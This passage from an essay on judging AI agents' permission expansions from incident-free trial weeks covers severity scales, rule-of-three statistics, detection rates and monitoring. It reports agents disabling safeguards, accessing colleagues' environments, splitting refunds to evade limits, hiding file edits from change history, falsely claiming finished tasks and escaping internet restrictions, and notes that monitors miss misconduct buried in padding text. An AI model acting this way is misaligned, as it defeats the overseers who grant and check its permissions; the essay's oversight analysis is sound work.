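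Under this compromise, teams still have an incentive to hide serious near misses, because reporting one delays the expansion of permissions. But reporting a routine refusal causes no delay, so teams will probably keep logging most refusals.

### A severity scale

The retailer could sort events as follows.

| Result | Events | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the week | Any completed breach of a stated limit; harm of the kind the limits exist to prevent; an attempt that failed only by chance; an attempt to get round a safeguard | The team repairs the cause and starts a new seven days |
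| Pauses the clock | A blocked attempt that could have caused serious harm; repeated blocked attempts of one kind; an event with unclear facts | Someone investigates, and the clock either resumes or returns to zero |
| Logged only | An ordinary error; a single minor blocked attempt after which the agent stopped or asked a person; a false alarm | Reviewers see it with the other evidence |

In the earlier example, the nine drafts that would have sent money to people other than the buyers would pause the clock. The employees acted as the safeguard, and nine attempts of the same kind suggest a common cause. If the team then rewrote the agent's instructions to fix the problem, that change would restart the full seven days under the retailer's rules on configuration changes.

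Paused time doesn't count towards the seven days, so the team has a reason to help find the cause quickly. A breach during the pause still fails the week. Otherwise, a team could take risks during a minor investigation without any breach counting against it.

### Applying the scale to real events

A company may call an event low-severity when it would still be enough to refuse an expansion. After pausing its long-running model and adding safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company considered all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gave three examples:

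- The model opened a second session of a coding tool with a flag that turns off approval requests and isolation, although it didn't need the flag.
- While looking into a missing resource, the model logged in to other computing environments belonging to its user. It also tried to log in to some belonging to colleagues, and failed. It had no good reason to do either.
- When its commands kept freezing, the model issued an instruction to stop every process it had permission to stop in that environment. The instruction timed out.

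These events took place in a replay, so they did not affect an observation period. OpenAI's account does not list the limits that applied to the model. If the limits required it to leave safeguards on and use only what the task needed, either the flag or the logins to the user's other environments would have made it fail the week. On their own, the attempts to access colleagues' environments would have paused the observation period, assuming access controls stopped them. Only chance kept the instruction to stop every process from working, so it would have made the model fail the week if the limits protected the work of other people or programs.

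OpenAI's description may have been reasonable for its decision about whether to restore limited access under continued monitoring. A team that wants to grant wider permissions needs stronger evidence, and if the agent turns off safeguards unnecessarily, that is a reason to refuse.

The Kiro outage raises the question of whether to count incidents that involve human error. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business used Kiro, an AI coding agent, with misconfigured access controls that gave it broader permissions than they intended. About 13 hours of downtime followed. This account comes from TechRadar's *AI agents can only be trusted as Junior Engineers*, an opinion article based on other reports and written by a director at a software consultancy. Amazon attributed the outage mainly to user error rather than a technical failure in Kiro, and said the tool usually requires approval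 from two people before it acts.

Under the scale, the week fails because of the outage, even if Amazon is right about the cause. The agent went beyond the authority that the engineers meant to give it, it completed the action, and the harm was considerable. The observation period tests the whole configuration, including access controls and approvals, so the outage counts even if a person with the same access might have caused it and it reveals little about Kiro. If staff can give the agent too much access by mistake at its current level, they can do the same after an expansion, when the agent can do more damage. If Amazon is right about the cause, a different model would not help, and the company should correct the access controls and check that the approval requirement can't lapse.

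Deciding whether to make the refund agent wait another week requires less care about blame than a court case does, because the wait isn't a punishment. The amended New York State Senate text lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, which is fair when the state is seeking a penalty.

### Four events from the refund agent's week

The following invented events take place while the agent can issue refunds of up to $25 without approval.

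| Event | Limit crossed | Completed | Harm | Contributor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts a $60 refund for a $40 kettle and an employee corrects it | None | No | None, but $20 possible | Agent | Logged only |
| The payment service refuses a $31 refund, so the agent pays $25 and then $6 | $25 per case | Yes | $31 paid without approval | Agent | Fails the week |
| A customer says that an $18 refund never arrived, although the log shows a payment | Unclear | Unclear | $18 possible | Unclear | Pauses the clock |
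| An administrator sets the daily limit at $10,000 instead of $1,000, and the agent pays $1,400 in correct refunds | $1,000 a day | Yes | None, but up to $9,000 a day of extra exposure to loss | Administrator | Fails the week |

The $31 refund that the agent split into two payments would be easy to miss. Neither payment is above $25, so an employee who examined them separately would find nothing wrong, and the retailer may well have owed the customer the full amount. The retailer can identify the breach because its $25 limit applies to the total paid on each case. If the limit had applied to each payment, the agent would have complied. The payment service should also add up payments on the same case, or the agent could split another refund the same way.

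The missing refund could be a bank delay or a payment to the wrong person. If the bank confirms a delay, the one-week count resumes. If the money went to someone else, the week counts as failed from the day of the payment.

The wrong daily limit is the hardest case, because the agent made no mistake and every customer received the right amount. The team might reasonably feel that an administrator's typing error shouldn't delay it. But an exemption would save it little time, because the administrator has to correct the limit, and changing a safeguard restarts the seven days anyway.

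### Who classifies, and how late discoveries count

The team that wants the expansion should supply the facts but not decide what counts as a breach. At the retailer, a duty manager in the fraud department could decide, and the independent reviewers could check the decisions later. People who use the agent shouldn't have the final say on alarms either. OpenAI's monitor can pause a session, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm is false. This is practical for daily work, but a user who wants a job finished has a reason to dismiss the alarm.

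Reporting laws are a partly useful model for deadlines, but most allow too much time. California allows 15 days after discovery for most incidents, as does the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, which sets shorter periods for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. A team could complete two one-week observation periods in 15 days. New York's 72-hour deadline is more suitable. The clock starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that it has, so a company can't put off the deadline by never reaching a conclusion.

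The retailer could pause the one-week count as soon as anyone reports a possible breach, and require a provisional classification within 24 hours and a final one within 72. The count can stay paused for longer if the retailer is waiting for a bank or another outside party. If the logs needed to decide are missing, the duty manager should treat the event as a breach, because otherwise the team would benefit from poor records.

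The EU allows providers to submit an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. It also forbids them to change the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, but the retailer can adopt both ideas now. Its engineers can stop the agent immediately, then save the logs and the exact configuration before they repair anything.

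An incident is dated to the day it happened, even if someone finds it much later. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April 2026, but the company did not discover it until late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached real systems. Forrester points out that many companies delete their logs before that much time has passed. A retailer might learn of a misdirected refund only when a customer checks a card statement a month later. By then, the agent could have completed all three permission steps.

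If the discovery comes before the decision on a step, the week fails. If it comes afterwards, the retailer granted the permission on a false premise and should require an employee's approval again until someone has established whether the same fault can recur. The retailer therefore has to keep the logs from each observation period for as long as the agent holds a permission that depended on it.

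Teams have little reason to look for old incidents when finding one can mean losing a permission they already have. The retailer should therefore give the search to someone else, such as the fraud department, which would be investigating customers' complaints about missing refunds anyway.

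## How much an incident-free week shows

Once the retailer has decided what counts as an incident, it can work out how likely a faulty agent is to get through the week without one. That likelihood depends mainly on how many tasks the agent does.

### The chance of a clean week

Let *p* be the incident rate, the chance that any one task leads to a safety-breach incident. Let *n* now stand for the agent's exposure, the number of tasks it carries out in the observation period. Each task has a chance of 1 − *p* of passing without an incident. If tasks are independent, so that an incident on one makes an incident on another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all *n* pass without one is

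(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An agent that causes one incident per 10,000 tasks would complete a week of 2,000 tasks without an incident about 82% of the time, because 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. The retailer would have to watch it for about 30,000 tasks, or 15 weeks, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident.

| Incident rate | Average incidents in 2,000 tasks | Chance of a clean week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 4 | 2% |
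| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 98% |

In practice the retailer has the opposite problem. It has seen a clean week and wants to know which incident rates are still plausible. The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which a clean week would have had less than a 5% chance. The boundary is where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small,

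*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Drug companies use the rule to put an upper limit on the frequency of a side effect that did not appear in a trial.

For 2,000 tasks without an incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. An agent with that rate would cause an average of three incidents in the next 2,000 tasks, so the retailer can't rule out three incidents next week even though it had none this week.

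The bound is a limit, not an estimate. The drug-safety guide warns that the rule can make side effects nobody has seen look more common than they are. Similarly, even an excellent agent gets a bound of about 6% after only 50 tasks, because nobody has watched it for long.

The 95% means that an agent at the bound would have had at least one incident during the week 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that this agent has a 95% chance of being better than the bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes the confidence level from the probability that a particular system is good enough, which also depends on what people knew about the system before the trial.

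A retailer can choose another confidence level by replacing the 3 with 2.3 for 90% or 4.6 for 99%, but it should be wary of anyone who chooses a low one. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's RAND report on self-driving cars, mentions that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, a clean week would give the refund agent a bound of 0.035%, which looks better than 0.15%, but half of all agents with a true rate of 0.035% would have passed.

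### Incidents that nobody notices

So far the calculation assumes that the retailer notices every incident. If monitoring has a detection rate of *d*, each task has a chance of *pd* of producing an incident that someone records. The log stays empty with a chance of (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, and the upper bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*).

If monitoring detects half of all incidents, the bound after 2,000 tasks doubles to 0.3%, or six incidents a week. If it detects 20%, the bound is 0.75%, or 15 incidents a week.

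*Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents respond when asked about burglaries and report none, burglary is probably rare there, but the same answer from only 10% would be much weaker evidence. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises people who read that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For an agent, these questions are about *d* and *n*.

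The detection rate can differ for each kind of incident. If the retailer monitors only payments, its detection rate for improper access to records is zero, and the formula gives no upper bound however many tasks the agent has done. The retailer also can't estimate *d* from an empty log, so it has to measure *d* separately.

Only tasks in which an incident could have happened should count towards *n*, so *n* also differs by kind of incident. If only 40 refunds a week fall under the $25 limit, the exact bound on misdirected payments after a clean week is about 7%, or three of the next 40. The other 1,960 tasks don't count, because the agent paid nothing on its own in them. To lower the bound to 1%, the retailer would need about 300 small payments with none misdirected, which would take seven and a half weeks.

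### Trying again after a failed week

The rule lets a team try again after an incident. Suppose an agent causes one incident per 1,000 tasks, and after each failed week its team makes a repair that has no effect. The agent has about a 14% chance of passing any single week, but over five weeks its chance of at least one clean week is

1 − (1 − 0.135)⁵ ≈ 52%.

If the seven-day count restarts right after each incident instead of at the start of the next week, the agent has more chances to go seven days without one. An agent that works at an even pace around the clock then has about an 82% chance of passing at some point in the five weeks, even though it is no safer in the week it passes than in the weeks it failed.

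Reviewers should therefore see every attempt. Ten incidents in 10,000 tasks suggest a rate of about one in 1,000, even if the last 2,000 tasks had none. The team's latest repair may make the earlier weeks irrelevant, but a repair can also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that most models of debugging assume that repairs work, although a bad one can add a new fault and make a program much less reliable. In their view, people can gain confidence in a repair only by running the software for a long time without a failure caused by that repair.

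The retailer could limit lucky passes by doubling the number of incident-free tasks required after each failure. An agent stuck at one incident per 1,000 tasks would have a 14% chance of passing at 2,000 tasks, 2% at 4,000 and 0.03% at 8,000. Its chance of ever passing would stay at about 15%, however often it tried. But doubling also delays a team that has repaired a fault, since its next trial takes two weeks. The retailer could reserve doubling for a second failure with the same cause.

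The record of failed attempts has to include what kind of incident happened. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers software that decides whether a self-driving car needs to intervene. Some logs record that the software failed but not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger. Even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Similarly, "three incidents" is a poor record for the refund agent if it could mean either three overpayments of $2 or three payments to strangers.

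### Idle and busy agents

An agent that does nothing for a week always passes. An agent that does 20 tasks with an incident rate of 1% per task passes 82% of the time, while one that does 200,000 tasks with a rate of one in 100,000 passes only 14% of the time. The agent that does 20 tasks is a thousand times as likely to cause an incident on each task, yet it is about six times as likely to pass.

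A minimum exposure deals with idle agents. If *q* is the highest incident rate the organisation would tolerate, the agent should complete at least

*n* = 3/(*qd*)

tasks without a recorded incident. Suppose the retailer would tolerate an average of one incident per 2,000 tasks and its monitoring notices 80% of them. The agent then needs 3/(0.0005 × 0.8) = 7,500 clean tasks, or nearly four weeks.

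| Highest tolerable rate | Tasks if monitoring notices everything | Tasks if it notices 80% | Weeks for the refund agent at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 375 | 0.2, so the seven-day minimum applies |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,750 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 7,500 | 3.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 18.8 |

The tolerable rate should depend on how much harm an incident could do under the new permission. Three misdirected refunds a week cost at most $75 with a $25 limit and $600 with a $200 limit. The retailer might accept the smaller loss, but it would probably want a much lower rate for opening strangers' records, because it can't undo the disclosure once someone has read them.

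This test is demanding. An agent whose incident rate is exactly the tolerable one passes only 5% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, its rate has to be about 28 times lower. An organisation that sets *q* very low as a precaution may reject nearly every good agent, and then start looking for excuses to ignore the result.

A busy agent can fail the rule even when the evidence that it rarely causes incidents is much stronger than for an agent that passes. If an agent has two incidents in 200,000 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its incident rate is about 6.3/200,000, or one in 32,000. For an agent with no incidents in 2,000 tasks, the bound is one in 667.

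There are reasons to fail the agent anyway. Two customers had their records exposed or their money sent elsewhere, and it doesn't help them that the agent handled 199,998 other tasks correctly. Each incident may also have a cause that the team can fix. But a zero-incident condition could permanently keep a very busy agent from gaining permissions.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) describe the same difficulty with fleets of self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They consider their method, which starts from a record without mishaps, suitable for a fleet's early days but inadequate later, when even an acceptably safe fleet will have driven far enough to have some mishaps. An organisation with a very busy agent would do better to replace the incident-free requirement with a maximum incident rate, set before the trial, and allow the number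 of incidents that fits it.

### What a week adds to a task count

An agent working through a backlog could issue 2,000 refunds in an afternoon. The formulas would give the same result as for 2,000 refunds issued over a full week, but the afternoon's refunds might all concern one recalled toaster model. Over a full week, the agent also handles the complaints that build up at the weekend and works during hours when few employees are on duty.

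A longer period also gives people time to discover incidents. Suppose customers report a missing refund five days after the agent sends it to the wrong account. By the end of the seventh day, the retailer will have heard only about mistakes from the first two days. It can then count only about 570 of the 2,000 tasks as incident-free, which raises the upper bound from 0.15% to 0.53%. The retailer could easily fix this by waiting another five days before the review, while the agent continues with its current permissions.

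Long tasks reduce the exposure in the same way. If an exchange takes four days from the first message to the last payment, only cases that begin in the first three days can finish within the week. The retailer should count finished cases, since many of the possible incidents would occur at the final payment.

Other conditions vary over cycles longer than a week. A random seven-day period includes the last day of a month about 23% of the time, so most trials would miss month-end accounting work. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter. The drug-safety guide applies the rule of three separately to subgroups such as age groups. The retailer could do the same for kinds of work, but a week with no month-end cases would give no bound on their incident rate.

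An incident-free week shows even less about rare attacks, because their timing depends on the attackers. If fraudsters launch a campaign against the agent once every ten weeks on average, about 90% of weeks will contain none. In such a week, the agent's 2,000 ordinary cases provide almost no evidence about how it would respond to an attack. Waiting for a real one would be slow and expensive, so the retailer should stage some attacks of its own.

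Even a trial that covers every kind of work applies only to the permissions the agent had at the time. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car's operating conditions change. After 200 clean scenarios under the new conditions, a cautious assessor's confidence was about 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raised it only to about 90%.

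### Incidents that come in clusters

The formulas assume that the outcome of each task is independent of the others, which is often wrong for software. For example, an out-of-date price list could make the agent refund too much to every customer who returns a certain coat, until someone corrects the list. Salako and Muhammad accept that independence is at best an approximation, because successive decisions by the same software may be linked.

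An agent is more likely to have an incident-free week if its incidents cluster, even when the average rate is the same. If an agent averages two incidents a week and they occur independently, it has about a 14% chance of an incident-free week. If they come in bursts of ten, with one burst every five weeks on average, the chance is about 82%.

For the same reason, 2,000 tasks may provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent tasks would. Suppose the week's tasks fall into 200 groups of ten similar cases, and the agent gets either all or none of a group right. The week is then effectively a test of 200 independent tasks, the upper bound is 1.5%, and the retailer can't rule out an average of 30 incidents a week. The retailer can't count such groups exactly, but reviewers can at least ask how many different products, payment methods and kinds of complaint the agent dealt with.

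*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a growing run of successes can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence in a claimed failure rate, once the assessor allows for the possibility that the tests are linked. A likely reason is that a very long run also suggests that the tests resemble one another. The paper finds that this doesn't happen if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults, as with a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor.

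A retailer can make a similar mistake by multiplying the failure rates of its safeguards without checking that they fail independently. Suppose the agent misdirects one refund in 100 and a second AI model fails to catch one mistake in 100. The combined rate is one misdirected refund in 10,000 only if the second model is no worse than usual at catching the agent's mistakes. If it misses all of them, the rate stays at one in 100.

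In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) of NASA considered three separately written programs that each fail once in a million runs and vote on every output. If the programs fail independently and run once a second, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments, separately written programs were more reliable together than alone, but the gain was much smaller than it would have been if they had failed independently. Some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle, so the programs tend to fail on the same ones.

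### What testing can't establish

The reliability literature began with systems whose failure could kill people. Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years for the first failure.

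Repairing faults as they are found doesn't help enough, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

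Their best-known result concerns software that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. If an observer starts with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After seven days without an incident, the refund agent would have a 50% chance of going another seven without one and a 25% chance of going another 21. This fairly summarizes the week's evidence for someone who knows nothing else about the agent and expects its work to stay the same.

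Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. For 95% confidence, they used the same formula as the retailer, with miles instead of tasks. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate like that to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

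But Kalra and Paddock also found that a few million miles without a failure would be enough to show acceptable rates of injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths. Testing is therefore impractical only when the tolerable rate is extremely low compared with the available exposure. The retailer can easily test for a rate of one misdirected refund in 2,000.

If the retailer would tolerate the agent deleting the whole customer database once in ten million tasks, it would need 30 million clean tasks, which would take the agent about 288 years. The retailer should withhold the credentials that make the deletion possible, because no trial of practical length would show that the agent will never use them.

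### Using what people already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, reply that developers also know something about a car from its design and earlier tests before it reaches the road. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such prior knowledge with new observations. But it requires someone to state a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify so many numbers.

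Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this value". The assessor then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that statement. According to Bishop and colleagues, this could reduce the 275 million miles to 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target.

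Bishop and colleagues apply the method to a decision much like the retailer's. A company runs a few vehicles, sees no mishaps and wants to know how much more it can let them do. In the simplest version, the assessor states a prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. The table shows how high that confidence must be after a clean trial, converted to a seven-day week with an unchanged workload.

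| How long the system should stay free of mishaps | Prior confidence needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a day and a half | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Another week | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Another five weeks | 84% | 92% | 98% |

To be 95% confident of another clean week, the retailer must have been 82% confident before the trial began. This figure is high because the method assumes the worst case, a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden last week but common enough to appear next week. At 2,000 tasks a week, such a fault would cause about one incident per 2,700 tasks.

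The prediction covers an amount of work, not a length of time. If the retailer doubles the agent's workload after the expansion, a prediction that would have covered one week covers only half a week. Changing the permission first and the workload later would be sensible.

Probably no one can be 82% confident that an AI agent has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues don't expect such confidence in systems that depend heavily on machine learning, but they think it plausible for very simple safety monitors in simple environments. The retailer's payment service, for example, may need only a few lines of code to check that a refund is no more than $25, and engineers can read and test that code thoroughly. They have no comparable way to check that the model will never confuse two customers. Prior evidence can therefore shorten the trial for breaches that a simple external check prevents,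 but it does little to shorten it for mistakes in the model's judgement.

A company's good record in expanding other agents' permissions doesn't add much either. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. Someone who started with no opinion of the method should give the next attempt a success probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three trouble-free expansions, the fourth would have an 80% chance of success, and even that assumes the agents are alike.

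Prior confidence can also be badly mistaken. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which thorough and costly safety assessments turned out to be wrong. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the abstract of a talk on self-driving cars, objects to using mishap-free operation to justify more operation. It argues that this exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the developer believes the system is probably perfect, and that phased releases have the same problem. The speaker proposes building up the safety case (the full argument and evidence that the system is safe) instead of relying on the miles driven.

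The objection is strongest where one mishap can kill someone. In the retailer's first live step, the daily limit caps losses at $1,000, so the retailer can afford to learn partly from experience.

Near misses also provide evidence, and they accumulate faster than incidents. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that when near misses are much more common than losses, a developer who finds and corrects their causes can gain confidence faster than losses occur. In the earlier example, the clean week gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the rate of misdirected refunds when an employee checks each one. But employees rejected nine misdirected drafts, which suggests a rate of about 0.45% without that check.

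### Whether one week is arbitrary

Nothing in these formulas singles out seven days, or the four weeks that the Cloud Security Alliance requires. Four weeks would give the refund agent 8,000 tasks and a bound of 0.04%, but an agent that did ten tasks a week would finish with only 40.

The difficulty remains under the retailer's three-step plan. The plan requires three clean weeks, or 6,000 tasks, which would give a bound of 0.05% if the agent had the same permissions throughout. But its permissions differ each week, so the first 2,000 tasks provide little evidence about the risks of the last step.

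A fixed period does have one advantage. If a team can choose when to stop counting, it will tend to stop while the record looks good. A number set in advance prevents this, although a number of tasks would do so just as well as a number of days. Seven days is also the shortest period that covers every day of the week. It therefore makes sense as a minimum, but an organisation shouldn't treat it as enough without checking the exposure. If the agent does *r* tasks a day, a better observation period in days would be

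the larger of 7 and 3/(*rqd*), plus the usual delay before people discover an incident.

The refund agent does about 286 tasks a day. With a tolerable rate of one in 2,000 and a detection rate of 80%, it would need to complete 7,500 tasks, which would take 27 days. A five-day delay would bring the total to 32 days. An agent that does 100,000 tasks a day would reach 7,500 within two hours, so its trial would last the minimum seven days, followed by the same delay.

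At 50 tasks a week, an agent would take almost three years to complete 7,500. An organisation whose agent does so few tasks can keep requiring a person's approval, or expand the agent's permissions by so little that the organisation could tolerate one incident in 100 tasks. At the same detection rate, the agent would then need to complete 375 tasks without a detected incident, which would take seven and a half weeks.

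## Monitoring the week, and what past trial periods caught and missed

The number of clean tasks the refund agent needs depends on the detection rate, which the retailer has only assumed to be 80%. The retailer can measure the real rate only if it prepares its logs, alarms and test cases before the seven days begin. Anthropic and OpenAI have described trials of their own agents in 2026, including incidents that their tests or monitoring missed.

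### What to record

For every action, the log should show the time, the case, the exact request the agent sent to a tool, the tool's reply, whether a safeguard blocked the action, whether an employee approved it, and the configuration in use. It should also include what the agent read before it acted. Without that, a reviewer who finds a strange refund can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or followed instructions hidden in a complaint.

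The retailer shouldn't rely on the agent's account of its own work. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases in which agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it tried to protect a secret by disabling its whole email program, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The refund agent's log should therefore use the payment service's record of whether a refund was issued. If the retailer compares that record with the agent's reports every night, it will find any refund that the agent reported as paid when no money moved.

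The agent also must not be able to change the log. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview edited files it had no permission to edit, then took steps to keep the edits out of the files' change history. At the retailer, the payment service and the customer database should each write their own log entries to storage that the agent has no credentials for.

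### Sequences of actions and reports from users

Alarms that check one action at a time miss breaches that the agent commits in stages, such as the $31 refund it paid as $25 and then $6. OpenAI reached the same conclusion about a model that works on its own for hours or days. OpenAI's earlier controls checked whether each action was allowed, and the monitor it built afterwards reads the whole session for signs that the model is getting round a restriction.

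For the refund agent, a similar monitor could flag actions that are suspicious only in combination, such as opening a complaint, closing it without a reply and reporting it as resolved.

Some patterns extend over several sessions. To test its methods, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had used the same memory file in several sessions. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's audit missed this behaviour, but its monitoring tools detected it. An agent with memory may likewise behave differently on day six than on day one, so the monitor needs access to records from earlier days.

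Reports from users can reveal problems that nobody thought to monitor. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes using a reasoning model to find and diagnose failures from the way users respond. The retailer could do this with customers' replies. A message such as "why did you mention my sister's order?" would suggest that the agent had broken the limit on records.

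But people report some errors more often than others. Customers will probably complain if they receive $10 too little, but probably not if they receive $10 too much. People whose records the agent opened will usually never find out.

### Measuring the detection rate

The basic method is to run known incidents through the retailer's monitoring as if they were new and count how many lead to a correct alert. The retailer already has nine suitable cases, the misdirected drafts that employees rejected in the drafting week. It can write others and mix them with ordinary cases so that whoever reads the alerts doesn't know which are planted.

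Suppose the retailer replays 50 cases with these results.

| Kind of incident | Replayed | Noticed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $25 paid on one case | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Payment to the wrong person | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Opening a stranger's records | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| All | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The overall figure matches the retailer's assumption only because of the mix of cases the retailer chose. For strangers' records, the rate is 55%. If the retailer would tolerate one such breach in 2,000 tasks, the agent needs 3/(0.0005 × 0.55), or about 10,900 clean tasks. That would take five and a half weeks instead of less than four, so the retailer might prefer to improve the alarm first and measure again.

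Fifty cases is also a small sample. Monitoring that detects only 68% of such incidents would still detect 40 or more of the 50 about one time in 20. A cautious reviewer could assume 68%, which raises the overall requirement from 7,500 to about 8,800 tasks.

The result is also likely to overstate how well the monitoring works, because known incidents are the ones somebody noticed, and those are probably easier to notice than the rest. The team can make the overstatement worse by adjusting its alarms until they catch all 50. It would be better to adjust them on half the cases and test them on the other half.

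Reading a random sample of tasks that raised no alarm partly corrects for this. OpenAI does something similar, according to the Diario TI news article *OpenAI*. It first runs a lightweight check on the model's internal activity, and still sends a random 5% of the traffic that passes to a more thorough reviewer.

Sampling can easily miss rare breaches, though. If an employee reads 100 unflagged refund cases and finds nothing wrong, the breach rate among all unflagged cases could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, or about 60 breaches a week. The retailer therefore also needs planted cases.

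Anthropic has published detection rates for an AI monitor that reviews its agents' work after the fact. The first column of figures is for the monitor in use when staff began working with Mythos Preview, and the second is for its replacement. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one.

| Material given to the monitor | Earlier monitor flagged | Later monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that staff made to test it | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
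| Real transcripts of reckless behaviour or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| A set of difficult test cases | 90% | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 68% | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |
| The best attack that an outside tester devised | About 0% | About 0% |
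| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The later monitor missed two of the seven real cases, and it did much worse when harmless text surrounded the misconduct. Quoting only the third row would give the false impression that it misses nothing. The company considers the version with text on both sides less like its actual arrangement, because it runs the monitor many times during a long session. The retailer could likewise check long cases at several points instead of once at the end.

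Anthropic's second stage discards 95% of this monitor's flags, so a researcher receives about 30 summaries a week. In a simple test, staff planted five bad transcripts in a day's traffic, and the second stage passed on four. It also failed to pass on two real incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage focuses on more serious risks.

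The detection rate should therefore cover every step from the breach to a correct decision about it. If the retailer's monitoring covers 90% of tasks, flags 90% of the breaches it covers, and employees judge 90% of those flags correctly, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If 1% of the retailer's 2,000 weekly tasks raise an alert, one employee can read all 20, so the retailer can avoid a second filter.

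### Stopping the agent

Monitoring can also detect a breach well before it ends. On 20 September 2026, a model in an OpenAI training run, while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, got past the restrictions on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, which the task did not authorise. Exame (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI's investigation found that an automatic stop had not happened as expected, which confused staff.

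Business Today gives the first two times and explains that the alert let the team investigate while the run was still under way, although the run should have ended by then.

The harm was slight because the chatbot didn't identify the person and asked for more information. OpenAI still suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days. It added two independent barriers, either of which would have prevented the access. In deliberate tests, researchers supplied code and hints, and found further faults in software and settings as well as unauthorised communication between agents. The company resumed work on 1 October. It considers the new protections sufficient but accepts that future models may find other gaps.

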